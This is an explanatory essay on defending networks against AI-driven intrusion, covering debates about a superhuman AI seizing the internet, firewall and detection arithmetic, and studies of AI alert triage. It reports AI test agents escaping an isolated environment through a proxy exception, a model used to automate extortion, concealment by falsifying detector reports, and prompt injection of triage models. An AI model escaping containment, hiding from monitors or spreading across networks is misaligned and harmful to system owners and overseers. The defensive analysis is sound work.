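# Network defences against AI-driven hacking, and whether a superhuman system could out-compute the defenders

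## The question, and how a network intrusion unfolds

A network intrusion happens when someone enters a computer network without its owner's permission, usually to steal data, extort money or do damage. Attackers and defenders both use programs for much of their work. Defenders use filters that drop unwanted traffic, software that watches for odd behaviour, and updates that repair flaws. AI models can now do parts of both jobs. People disagree about what would happen if an attacking system became far more capable than any human hacker. Some expect ordinary defences and the cost of computation to stop or at least contain it, while others expect it to find ways in faster than people could close them.

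### The dispute in its holders' terms

Much of the argument took shape in online forums about AI risk in the first half of the 2010s. One exchange started from the claim that a superhuman machine connected to the internet would be everywhere "moments later". When a sceptic pressed them, most of the claim's defenders retreated to minutes or hours, with bandwidth as the limit. They pointed out that lone criminals already run botnets (networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator), some with millions of machines.

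Their reasoning rested on the zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it. An attacker who has a zero-day and a working exploit, a program that uses it, needs a few milliseconds to reach a target and a few more to run the exploit there. Each captured computer then attacks others. If the number of captured computers doubles every ten seconds, 33 doublings take it from one to more than eight billion in under six minutes. The thinking takes far longer, but the attacker can do all of it beforehand. One participant therefore estimated that an attacker who did not mind being noticed could gain control of most connected computers in a few minutes.

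The doubling calculation shows how fast an exploit can reach every machine it works on, but not how many such machines there are. Sceptics argued that this number is limited because most computers sit behind routers, which pass traffic between networks and often filter it. A flaw in Windows doesn't affect a Cisco router, so an attacker with one flaw would get the machines that were badly protected anyway, many of which are already in botnets. The other side replied that routers have flaws too, and that a serious attacker would have exploits for many products, as intelligence agencies do.

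The sceptic then made the best comparison in the exchange, to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA has exploits, data and thousands of staff, yet the sceptic doubted that it could seize the internet moments after a president ordered it to, and asked why an AI that starts with less should do better. The answer was that the NSA may already have quiet access to a great deal, after years of preparation. This is probably true, but it concedes part of the original claim, because most of the time then goes into preparation and very little into the final takeover.

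The sceptics also expected someone to notice an attack and respond. Researchers run honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks, and watch blocks of unused internet addresses, where any traffic is suspect. With help from network operators, they can trace traffic back one hop at a time. The sceptics' opponents answered that an attacker can relay its traffic through chains of machines that keep no logs, and can make its software look like ordinary criminal malware, which defenders don't treat as an emergency.

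### Three claims that get run together

In much of this discussion, people were arguing about different things, because "the AI could take over the internet" combines three claims: that the AI can get through the defences, that it can do so undetected, and that it can obtain enough computation. Each needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

The forum participants argued about how much work it takes to find the flaws that let an intruder through. One said that the mathematical tools that analyse programs work only on small pieces of code, and that a whole operating system would need an infeasible amount of computation. Others answered that finding every flaw is extremely hard but finding some is routine, and cited a method that had found 18 unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Their argument is the better one,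 since an intruder needs very few flaws. The sceptics had a stronger argument about provably correct software. A correct program stays correct however clever the attacker is, and researchers had already built prototype operating systems with proofs of correctness. One sceptic expected such methods to end the opportunity for attackers within ten to fifteen years. More than ten years have passed, and *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, reports that new vulnerabilities are still turning up.

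*Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* makes the most extreme claim about staying unseen. The essay imagines a tool, which people might build well before any AI matches humans in general, that finds or creates flaws, steals the keys that protect encrypted data, hides from every detection method and resists removal. It could spread across the world "quietly within minutes". A commenter objected that devices and detection set-ups vary enormously, and that the tool would have to fool all of them or stop the news of its discovery from getting out. The essay's author replied that there are thousands or tens of thousands of distinct set-ups, and that software in control of a machine can falsify what the detector on that machine reports. This works much less well against a separate device that watches the traffic, unless the intruder has already captured that device too, which is what the argument has to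 show. The "few minutes" estimate from the forums also assumed that the attacker ignores detection. No one in these exchanges gave a reason to expect the fastest takeover to also be the quietest.

An attacker needs computation to search for flaws and to run the AI itself, and an AI that leaves its original hardware needs somewhere else to run. A sceptic with a background in computing doubted that a hundred random machines on the internet would give even ten times the power of one, because they would spend their time exchanging results over slow links. Those on the other side compared botnets with the computers that rendered the film *Avatar*, which had 104 terabytes of memory in total. Matching that would take 26,000 home computers with 4 gigabytes each, or 52,000 if the botnet used only half of each computer's memory to avoid annoying the owners. Criminals at the time rented out botnets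 of 80,000 to 120,000 machines for about $200 a day.

The calculation holds for rendering film, where each computer can work on its own frame, but it is weak evidence about an AI whose parts must exchange data constantly. The AI could also earn money online and rent servers like any other customer, a possibility that deserved more attention. If it did, it would not need a botnet, and network defences would not stop it from getting computing power.

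An intruder in one company needs a way in, some hours without interruption and fairly modest computation. Taking over the internet requires entry to very many different systems, and either lasting concealment or enough strength to survive discovery. Proof that an AI can break into one company therefore does not settle whether it could take over the internet.

### What an intruder has to deal with

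Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of the sender and the destination. A packet also carries a port number, which tells the receiving computer which program should get the data. Web traffic, for instance, normally uses port 443. A service is a program that waits at a port and answers what arrives. A network's attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to misuse. Services that accept packets from strangers make up a large part of it, and staff who read email from strangers make up much of the rest.

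A credential is something that proves to a service that a user is allowed to use it, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a temporary token that the service issues after login. A thief who has one doesn't need to find a flaw in the software, because the service is working as intended.

A patch is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability. It protects a computer only once somebody installs it, and attackers can learn from its release that the vulnerability exists. For a while after the release, the flaw is public and many machines still have it. A zero-day is worse for the defender because there is no patch to install.

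### One company, stage by stage

Tilbrook Seeds is an invented firm that sells garden seed by post and employs forty people. It has a web shop, a gateway through which staff log in from home, forty laptops, a file server, an accounts server, and a directory server that records who may use what. A contractor looks after these systems on Tuesdays. Instead of its own security operations team (the people who read alerts and respond to intrusions), the firm uses an outside monitoring company.

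An intrusion starts with finding targets. The attacker, or the attacker's program, sends packets to many addresses and notes which ports answer. At this point Tilbrook may be just one line in a long list. The defence that matters here is a small attack surface. A packet filter (firewall), which passes or drops traffic according to rules about its source, destination and type, can let outsiders reach only the shop and the gateway. If the contractor set up a test server in the spring and forgot it, the attacker finds a third target. Alerts help little, because such probes reach every address on the internet all day long.

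An attacker can first get in through a vulnerability in a service, a stolen or guessed credential, or an employee who opens a malicious attachment. Prompt patching closes many of the known flaws. A second proof of identity at login, such as a code on a phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. The packet filter offers limited protection because it has to leave the gateway's port open for staff. Suppose the attacker logs in through the gateway as a warehouse clerk who used the same password on a website whose records leaked.

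The clerk's account can read little beyond the stock list, so the attacker has to gain privileges, the rights of an administrator. These might come from a flaw in the laptop's software or from an administrator's password left in a file. Patches help here too, though owners tend to neglect these machines because no outsider can reach them directly. Endpoint protection, the software on each computer that blocks or reports suspicious behaviour, has its first good chance to work at this stage, as does a rule that nobody uses an administrator's account for everyday work.

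Once attackers have better rights, they can move from one compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The attacker goes from the laptop to the file server, and from there towards the directory server, which controls everyone's access. Packet filters between parts of the network can block this, for example by stopping a warehouse laptop from reaching the accounts server, which it has no need to use. Intrusion detection software watches traffic or machines for signs of an attack. Lateral movement gives it something definite to look for, such as a clerk's laptop contacting thirty other machines at two in the morning. A hardened network has strong access controls, current patches and few exposed services. Tilbrook, like many small firms, has one undivided network in which every machine can connect to every other.

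Finally, the attacker copies the customer records, then encrypts the files to demand a ransom. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the copying, and backups that can't be reached from the network greatly weaken the ransom demand. If the monitoring company sees the alert in time, it can cut off the affected machines and cancel the stolen credentials, limiting the damage to a disruption the business can recover from.

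Tilbrook's case shows where two seemingly contradictory sayings about security apply. The saying that attackers need only one flaw while defenders must close them all describes entry. The saying that attackers must get every step right while defenders need to catch only one describes everything after entry, as long as somebody is watching. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises planning on the assumption of compromise. It puts weight on the later stages for this reason, since patching alone cannot keep out a zero-day. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the ways AI can help defenders along similar lines. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI published with Britain's own NCSC, lists system hardening, most of which has to happen before the attacker arrives, along with detection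 and investigation of threats, and mitigation and response.

Real cases follow the same order. The AI developer Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had disrupted a criminal who used its Claude model to automate an entire attack. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Claude surveyed networks, entered them and collected victims' credentials, then worked out which data to steal, how much money to demand and how to word the extortion emails.

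### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps towards a goal by itself. Its first advantage in an intrusion is speed. Tilbrook's contractor comes on Tuesdays, so an agent that gets in on a Wednesday has six days to work before the next visit, and each step takes it seconds or minutes. Agents can also attack a known flaw sooner. Schneier on Security recounts that in September 2025 a research team showed it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, went further in 2026, reporting that finding flaws once took weeks and now takes minutes, and that attackers target flaws far faster than owners can patch them. That is a journalist's summary, not a measurement, but defenders do face a delay. After a British government pilot used AI to look for flaws in departments' public code, the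 UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reported that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because each finding still had to pass through people who set priorities and reviewed the repair.

The number of copies matters as much as their speed. A skilled human intruder can work on a few networks at once, while an operator can start as many AI agents as the available computers will run. Holden Karnofsky builds a much larger argument on this point in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone. His argument doesn't require any of them to be a genius. For network defence, the more immediate consequence is that no organisation is too small to attack. Tilbrook's best protection used to be that no expert would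 spend a week breaking into a seed merchant's network.

An agent can also adapt when a step fails. It can read the error message, work out what it is facing and try something else, whereas a worm, the older kind of self-spreading program, carries a fixed set of exploits and fails on any machine that none of them fits. This adaptability weakens the forum sceptics' point that each product needs its own flaw, since the agent can look for a different way past each product, but it does not remove the point. Every failed attempt uses computation and may leave a trace in a log, so an agent that succeeds through persistence gives a watchful defender more to notice.

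Britain's NCSC found in its assessment of the threat up to 2027 that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make elements of intrusion more effective and efficient. The phrase comes from the government's fixed scale of probability terms. In early July 2026, SecurityWeek quoted the agency as having "not yet seen" fully autonomous attacks that covered every stage of an intrusion into real systems. Later incidents bear on that statement.

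### What "superhuman" could mean

In *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that AI systems, free of human limits, would change hacking's "speed, scale, and scope". These are three different senses in which a system could be "superhuman", and participants in the forum exchanges seldom distinguished them.

An attacker could be superhuman in speed, doing in minutes what takes a good human intruder days. That speed would weaken any defence that waits for a person, such as an analyst who reads alerts in the morning. Automatic measures, such as a filter rule or a second login factor, would work about as well as before.

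The system could also be superhuman in cost, no better than a competent professional but cheap enough to run against everyone at once. Each company's defences would face nothing new, but more companies would come under skilled attack, and more would be breached through old, known weaknesses that no one had bothered to exploit.

The most alarming meaning is an attacker that finds ways in that no person would, through flaws in code that experts have examined for years or combinations of faults that look harmless separately. Patching does little against such an attacker, because there is no patch for a flaw that only the attacker knows. Evidence of this ability is harder to get than evidence of speed or low cost. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model can identify zero-days and turn them into working exploits, as New Zealand's NCSC noted in its advice to organisations, but human researchers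 do that too. Stronger evidence would be an AI finding flaws that capable people had looked for and missed, along with proof that its advantage was more than patience. Even this attacker could not exploit a service that Tilbrook had switched off or find a flaw in a program that has none.

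## What packet filters and intrusion detection can and cannot stop

Tilbrook can't switch off most of its services because its staff need them, but outsiders have no legitimate reason to reach them. A packet filter lets the firm keep those services running for staff while blocking outsiders.

### A short table of rules

Suppose the contractor installs a packet filter between Tilbrook's network and the internet and gives it four rules. The filter checks each packet against the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

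| Rule | From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere on the internet | web shop | 443 | pass |
| 2 | anywhere on the internet | staff login gateway | 443 | pass |
| 3 | staff laptops | anywhere on the internet | 443 | pass |
| 4 | anywhere | anywhere | any | drop |

A customer's browser sends a packet to the shop at port 443, and rule 1 lets it through. A stranger's scanning program then tries the file server at port 445, which Windows computers use to share files. Rules 1 and 2 name other destinations and rule 3 covers only packets from staff laptops, so rule 4 applies and the filter drops the packet. Rule 4 also protects the forgotten test server, although no rule names it.

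Rule 4 makes this a "default-deny" table. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this design. The opposite design passes everything except what the owner has listed as dangerous, so it protects only against dangers that somebody thought of. Scarfone and Hoffman add that most organisations are less strict about outgoing traffic, because their staff use so many outside services. Rule 3 is stricter and lets laptops out only to web servers. If an intruder already controls a laptop, rule 3 closes some of the routes by which stolen data could leave, but the intruder's program can still use the web port, just as the clerk's browser does.

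As it stands, the rule table would stop Tilbrook's staff from using websites. A laptop's request to a website passes under rule 3, but the website's answer travels from the internet to a laptop, so it matches only rule 4. Early filters looked at each packet in isolation, so they needed an extra rule to admit anything that looked like an answer, and attackers could forge such packets. Modern filters keep a list of open connections, called the state table. When a laptop contacts a website, the filter checks the request against the rules, then records both addresses, both port numbers and the stage the connection has reached. The filter lets the website's answer through because it matches this record, and drops a forged answer because it matches no record.

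Some traffic, such as most queries that translate a website's name into its address, has no formal beginning or end. The filter records each outgoing query, lets the answer in, and deletes the record after a set time.

### Why cleverness does not open a closed port

An exploit works by sending data that makes a flawed program misbehave, and a more capable attacker is better at choosing that data. But rule 4 blocks every packet that a stranger sends to port 445 on the file server, whatever else the packet contains. Even if the file server's software has a severe flaw and the attacker understands it perfectly, the attacker can't use it from the internet.

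In an online discussion of AI systems that break out of test environments, one participant contrasted this with picking a lock. A lock's mechanical parts always have some play, so a skilled enough lockpicker can open any lock. Software has no such play, so an intrusion needs a path through the code that the programmer left open, and no amount of skill will help if there is none. The participant admitted that closing every unwanted path is extremely hard, so the argument applies much better to a closed port than to a web shop with a million lines of code.

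An attacker who meets a closed port has to find some other input that the target will accept. Tilbrook's other inputs are the shop, the gateway, the emails and web pages that staff open, and the filter itself, which has to process even the packets it rejects. Engineers can make this list very short for a device that runs a single program from memory that software can't rewrite, accepts only messages of a fixed size and format, and requires cryptographic proof of who sent each one. Even a superhuman hacker would have few ways to attack such a device. Tilbrook can't run its shop this way because it sells seed to the public.

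### What the filter has to let through

Rule 1 admits every packet for the shop's web port. If the shop's software has a flaw, the exploit arrives with the same destination and port number as a customer's order, and a plain packet filter does not examine a packet's contents. Scarfone and Hoffman wrote in 2009 that attacks had moved into the content of ordinary applications, which had made firewalls less effective in general.

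The usual response is to filter at the application level, with a firewall that inspects the content and can block an email with a program attached or a user name a thousand characters long. A proxy, which is stricter, accepts the outsider's connection itself and opens a separate one to the server, so the two machines never communicate directly. Proxies for incoming traffic had become rare by 2009 because a proxy must reproduce every feature of the server behind it, and users lose any that it can't.

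A filter of this kind can reject an absurd user name without information about the flaw it exploits. But it has no basis for rejecting a normal-looking request that triggers a previously unknown fault, and an attacker who surpasses human experts would be strongest at finding such faults. Encryption also limits filtering, because a filter without the keys receives only scrambled data, and its owner must either pass or block all of it. Some proxies can decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again.

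An attacker who logs in with the warehouse clerk's stolen password sends no malicious request for the filter to find, but Tilbrook can still limit what the attacker can do with the login. Scarfone and Hoffman describe gateways that restrict each user to particular machines and check whether the user's computer has current updates before admitting it. The first measure would keep a thief with the clerk's password from reaching the accounts server.

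A packet filter is itself a computer that receives packets from strangers. Scarfone and Hoffman advise owners to patch it, and to have it drop packets addressed to the filter itself unless it offers a service that needs them. Many firms do run such a service, because they put the staff gateway on the same device so that the filter can inspect staff traffic after decrypting it. This exposes a login page to the internet on the machine that enforces all the other rules. Application-level filtering also adds risk, because inspecting more complicated data takes more code, and any of that code may contain flaws. A plain filter that checks only a few fields in each packet is hard to break into, but exploits can easily pass through it.

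In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and reached the internet. People who discussed the case online traced the escape to an exception in the isolation that let the agents install software packages through a proxy, which was either flawed or misconfigured.

### Dividing the network, or unplugging it

On Tilbrook's undivided network, each of the forty laptops and five servers can open a connection to the other 44 machines, which makes 1,980 possible connections. The contractor could segment the network by placing filters between its parts. The shop and the gateway would go into one zone, called a DMZ (demilitarised zone), and the accounts server into another. The filters would let every laptop contact the file server and the directory server, let three accountants' laptops also contact the accounts server, and allow five connections between servers.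 This would leave 88 of the 1,980 possible connections.

A filter between segments does not affect traffic within a segment, so two laptops in the same segment could still reach each other. Each laptop therefore needs its own filter. Scarfone and Hoffman note that an intruder with administrator's rights on a machine can switch off its filter. The filters on the other 39 laptops would still block connections from that machine.

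The 88 remaining connections include some of the most valuable. All forty laptops must reach the directory server because staff log in through it, so an intruder could exploit a new flaw there from any captured laptop. Segmentation confines the intruder to a few known routes, which makes detection easier, but it depends on people maintaining it. Scarfone and Hoffman warn that the administrator of an inner filter may rely on the outer one to block something and may never hear that the outer filter's rules have changed. Staff also set up unofficial internet connections that bypass the filters.

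A machine with no network cable or radio link receives no packets, which is why operators of US nuclear power plants keep the computers that control safety systems off the internet. Some filters pass traffic in one direction only, so a sensitive machine can send out its readings but nothing outside can open a connection to it.

People still have to carry updates and data to a disconnected machine, any of which could carry an attack. The owner also loses most of the benefits of a network. Tilbrook can't take its shop offline, but it can keep its backups disconnected most of the time. If the contractor connects a backup drive for two hours every Tuesday and then puts it in a drawer, the drive is exposed for about 1% of the week. An intruder still in the network on Tuesday could damage that drive, so the firm needs several drives and should keep some older copies.

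### Where the defender sets the pace

An attacker can do much of the work of an intrusion on their own hardware, as fast as that hardware allows. But when guessing a password at a login page, the attacker has to wait for the server to answer each guess, and the server's owner can limit the number of guesses.

A random password of eight characters, each chosen from the 26 small letters, 26 capitals and ten digits, has 62⁸ possible values, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴. If the server accepts ten guesses an hour for an account, the attacker gets 87,600 guesses a year and needs about 2.5 billion years to try every password. On average, the right one would turn up halfway through. A data centre would take as long as a laptop, because the server limits the rate of guesses.

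The result depends on conditions that owners often fail to meet. The server must count guesses against the account, not the sender's address. Otherwise a million hijacked computers would get a million times as many guesses and finish in about 2,500 years, and they would guess a shorter password in a practical time. The password must also be random. One on a list of the 10,000 most common passwords would be guessed within 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a reused one like the clerk's would be guessed at the first attempt. With a limit in place, knowing the clerk's habits helps the attacker far more than computing power, which is almost useless. The limit also lets a stranger keep the clerk from logging in by using up her ten guesses every hour.

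The limit holds only while the server checks the guesses. An attacker who steals the server's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses on private machines, where more computing power allows faster guessing.

Limits on outgoing traffic work on the same principle, though they protect a small firm less. If the filter lets a server send one megabit per second, an attacker needs 46 days to copy out half a terabyte of engineering drawings. Tilbrook's customer list might be only 50 megabytes, which would take under seven minutes.

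### Signatures and anomalies

Intrusion detection examines what the filters have let in. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known bad patterns, such as a sequence of bytes from a malicious program. Anomaly detection records what is usual for a user or machine and raises an alert when something departs from it.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the weaknesses of signature and anomaly detection. Signature detectors have trouble with attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection could catch new attacks and the misuse of legitimate accounts, but it needs a lot of computing power and can learn to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal if that behaviour is in its training data. The paper also reviews a test of signature detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply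 on attacks that were new to the detectors.

An attacker who writes fresh code therefore weakens signatures most. Much of a signature's value comes from sharing, because a security firm that obtains malicious code from one victim can turn it into a pattern that protects its other customers. If an AI agent writes new code for each victim, a narrow pattern based on one victim's code won't protect the others. Defenders can respond with looser signatures, which describe what malicious code does rather than exactly how it is written. As Axelsson pointed out, looser signatures catch more variants of an attack but also raise more false alarms.

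An intruder using new code still has to do the same things after getting in. The clerk's laptop still contacts thirty other machines at two in the morning, so anomaly detection remains useful. The difficulty is knowing what is usual. At Tilbrook, orders triple every March, temporary staff arrive with new accounts, and people log in late at night to clear the backlog, all of which is unusual but harmless. The anomaly detectors in Axelsson's review raised false alarms at least ten times as often as he thought tolerable. Detectors have improved since then, but the arithmetic behind his limit applies to any detector.

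### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company larger than Tilbrook handles a million connections a day, twenty of them hostile. Its detector raises an alert on 99% of the hostile connections and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Real alerts: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- False alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 19.8 ÷ 1,019.8 ≈ 1.9%

About 2% of the alerts are real. People who hear that a detector catches 99% of attacks tend to assume that an alert is almost certainly an attack. They overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The table compares different detectors on the same traffic.

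| Hostile connections detected | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 19.8 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 19.8 | 10 | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 14 | 10 | 58% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the result far more than perfect detection, which barely changes it. Even a detector that misses three hostile connections in ten gives analysts a far better list if it rarely raises a false alarm. Axelsson's example, a small office that logs a million records a day, has the same proportion of hostile records. He concluded that a useful detector needs fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 events. He also cited research on power station and paper mill operators suggesting that people stop trusting an alarm long before 98% of its warnings are false.

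If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the company's 1,020 daily alerts take 170 hours, or the full shifts of 21 people. Most companies can't pay for that, so many alerts get a quick look or none at all. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites the breach at the US retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts that were missed among the many others.

The calculation somewhat overstates the defender's difficulty because it treats each connection separately. If the twenty hostile connections all belong to one intrusion, an analyst needs to recognise only one of them. An analyst who opened fifty alerts at random would have about a 64% chance of opening at least one real one, or about 10% if the intruder needed only two connections. False alarms therefore help an attacker skilled enough to succeed in very few steps far more than one who succeeds by trying everything.

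Cheap AI agents could also raise the proportion of connections that are hostile. Axelsson doubted that hostile activity would ever grow fast enough to matter, which was reasonable in 2000. If agents made hostile connections a hundred times as common, at 2,000 in a million, two thirds of the same detector's alerts would be real. Analysts would face about 3,000 alerts a day instead of 1,020, and dismissing them would be far more dangerous.

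### AI as a reader of alerts

Triage means deciding which alerts to close and which to pass on for investigation. An AI model can do it much faster than a person. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing AI systems take three to five seconds an alert, which it considers too slow for real-time work. At that speed, one copy of such a model could triage the company's 1,020 alerts in an hour and a half at most. Examining all million connections would take between 35 and 58 copies running day and night, so it makes sense to have a detector that needs little computing power select the alerts and to use the model on those.

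The accuracy of the models matters more than their speed, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a small test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly on one set of data, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96% right on another. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 51% on the first set and 75% on the second, mostly because it mistook harmless alerts for attacks. Only five of the 35 alerts were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. That sample is too small to show whether a model would miss one attack in five or one in fifty.

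*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) bears directly on the base-rate problem. Its model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, along with facts about the user such as role and usual working hours. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence showed a real attack, so 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue entirely.

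At those rates the company's thousand false alarms would shrink to a hundred, and its twenty real alerts to between nine and thirteen. About one alert in ten would be real, up from one in fifty, and two or three analysts could read them all. But the model would discard seven to eleven real alerts. This may be worthwhile for an intrusion that produced many alerts, since some would survive, but it could remove the only warning of a quiet one.

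Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied why models wrongly close attack alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated attack and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. The agents had to search the surrounding records for evidence. Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing, which the agents often took as a reason to close the alert. After such searches, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse, with one method of self-review correcting 16 wrong decisions but changing 79 right ones to wrong.

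Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents in a system called AIDA. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, who would have received about 229 alerts, 218 of them real. If AIDA did as well on the company's thousand false alarms, only about eleven would get through, and nearly two thirds of the alerts analysts read would be real.

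That would largely solve the base-rate problem, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and in this sample they never fired on harmless activity. In hindsight, forwarding every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught two more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from scanning, the stage at which defenders learn least, and only two came from an intruder gaining privileges. The comparison between the methods is still informative, since all used the same alerts and the same underlying model, but the 3.1% figure is probably a poor guide to performance against a quiet intruder.

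A company can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by letting the model sort alerts but not close them. *CORTEX* mentions an earlier system, ALERTPRO, that ranks alerts by importance. If the model misjudges a real attack, the alert moves down the list instead of disappearing, though an overworked analyst may never reach it.

An AI that reads security data is also a new target, because attackers write some of the text it reads. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* lists prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to mislead the model, among the risks. In another forum discussion, a participant sketched a way to contain the damage if an attacker captures a machine that inspects traffic. The inspecting machines can't send their own messages to the central machine. A simple separate device sends their alerts in a fixed format, and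 each inspecting machine must also give a regular signal, so that a missing signal raises an alarm. An attacker who captured one inspecting machine could still make it send false alerts, or make it report nothing while the signal continued. The participant accepted this and noted that the second case looks the same from outside as a detector failing to notice the attack. The design keeps an attacker from using one captured inspecting machine to capture the rest. This addresses part of the problem described in *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, which predicts that malicious software will falsify what detectors report.

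### AI as a writer of rules

Reading alerts faster helps only if the defence can change in response. *CORTEX* cites IBM's 2025 average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Defenders spend part of that time working out which rule would stop the intruder without disrupting the business, and they usually can't test rules on the live network.

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, had AI agents devise countermeasures to attacks on a copy of a company network that ran the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. One agent suggested a countermeasure, such as a firewall rule or a tighter server setting, another wrote the commands, and a third criticised them. The researchers then replayed the same attack against the changed network and checked that machines could still reach each other and the web. Over 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the countermeasures hindered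 the attack and left the network working, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools.

A countermeasure counted as a success if it reduced the attacker's progress at all. Combining the approved countermeasures removed 52% of the attack's steps by the fourth one, and further ones added nothing. The check on the network was also light, and a rule that cut the accountants off from their database could have passed it.

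The largest limitation, which Frydman and colleagues acknowledge, is that their attacker followed a fixed script and did not react to the new rules. This was necessary for a fair comparison before and after, but an AI agent that met a blocked connection would try something else. The result therefore shows that agents can write working rules against a past attack, but leaves open how well they would keep up with one in progress. The system also does not change the live network itself. A person has to install whatever it recommends, which at Tilbrook means waiting until Tuesday.

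## Physical and mathematical limits on an attacker's computation

The server behind Tilbrook's login page limits how many guesses an attacker gets. But an attacker who has copied an encrypted file or recorded encrypted traffic can guess offline on private machines, as fast as those machines can run. The claim that a superhuman system could compute its way in is strongest for offline guessing, because no defender can slow the guessing.

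Encryption scrambles data with a secret number called a key. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, each of which is a 0 or 1. An attacker without the key can try every possible key until the decrypted data makes sense, which is called exhaustive search. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and each additional bit doubles that number.

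### The energy that a guess costs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing information always costs some energy. A memory cell that may hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so only one state remains. Physicists describe this with entropy, which equals k ln W for W equally likely states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasure therefore lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T they gain it as heat of at least kT ln 2. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is

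1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

If a machine erased only one bit for each key it tried, searching all 128-bit keys would use 2¹²⁸ times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature. That is about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, which is close to the United Kingdom's annual electricity use. On average, the machine would find the right key halfway through the search.

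A large government could afford that much electricity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. A site that size would use 270 terawatt-hours in 33 years. Landauer's limit therefore does not by itself rule out a search of 128-bit keys, although people often cite it as if it did.

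Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The best guide to their efficiency is Bitcoin mining, where machines do nothing but compute a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody knows how to reverse. Bitmain rates its Antminer S21 Pro mining machine at 15 joules per trillion hashes, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per hash, which is about five billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A chip built to try AES keys would probably use a similar amount per key, within a factor of ten or so. The table applies both the Antminer figure and Landauer's minimum to keys of different lengths.

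| Key length | Possible keys | Energy at one erased bit per key | Energy at 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per key | Time at 946 megawatts with the real chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0002 joules | 0.3 kilowatt-hours | 0.001 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3,500 joules | 5 gigawatt-hours | 5 hours |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules | 5.1 × 10²⁷ joules | 1.7 × 10¹¹ years |
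| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | 1.7 × 10⁶⁶ joules | 5.8 × 10⁴⁹ years |

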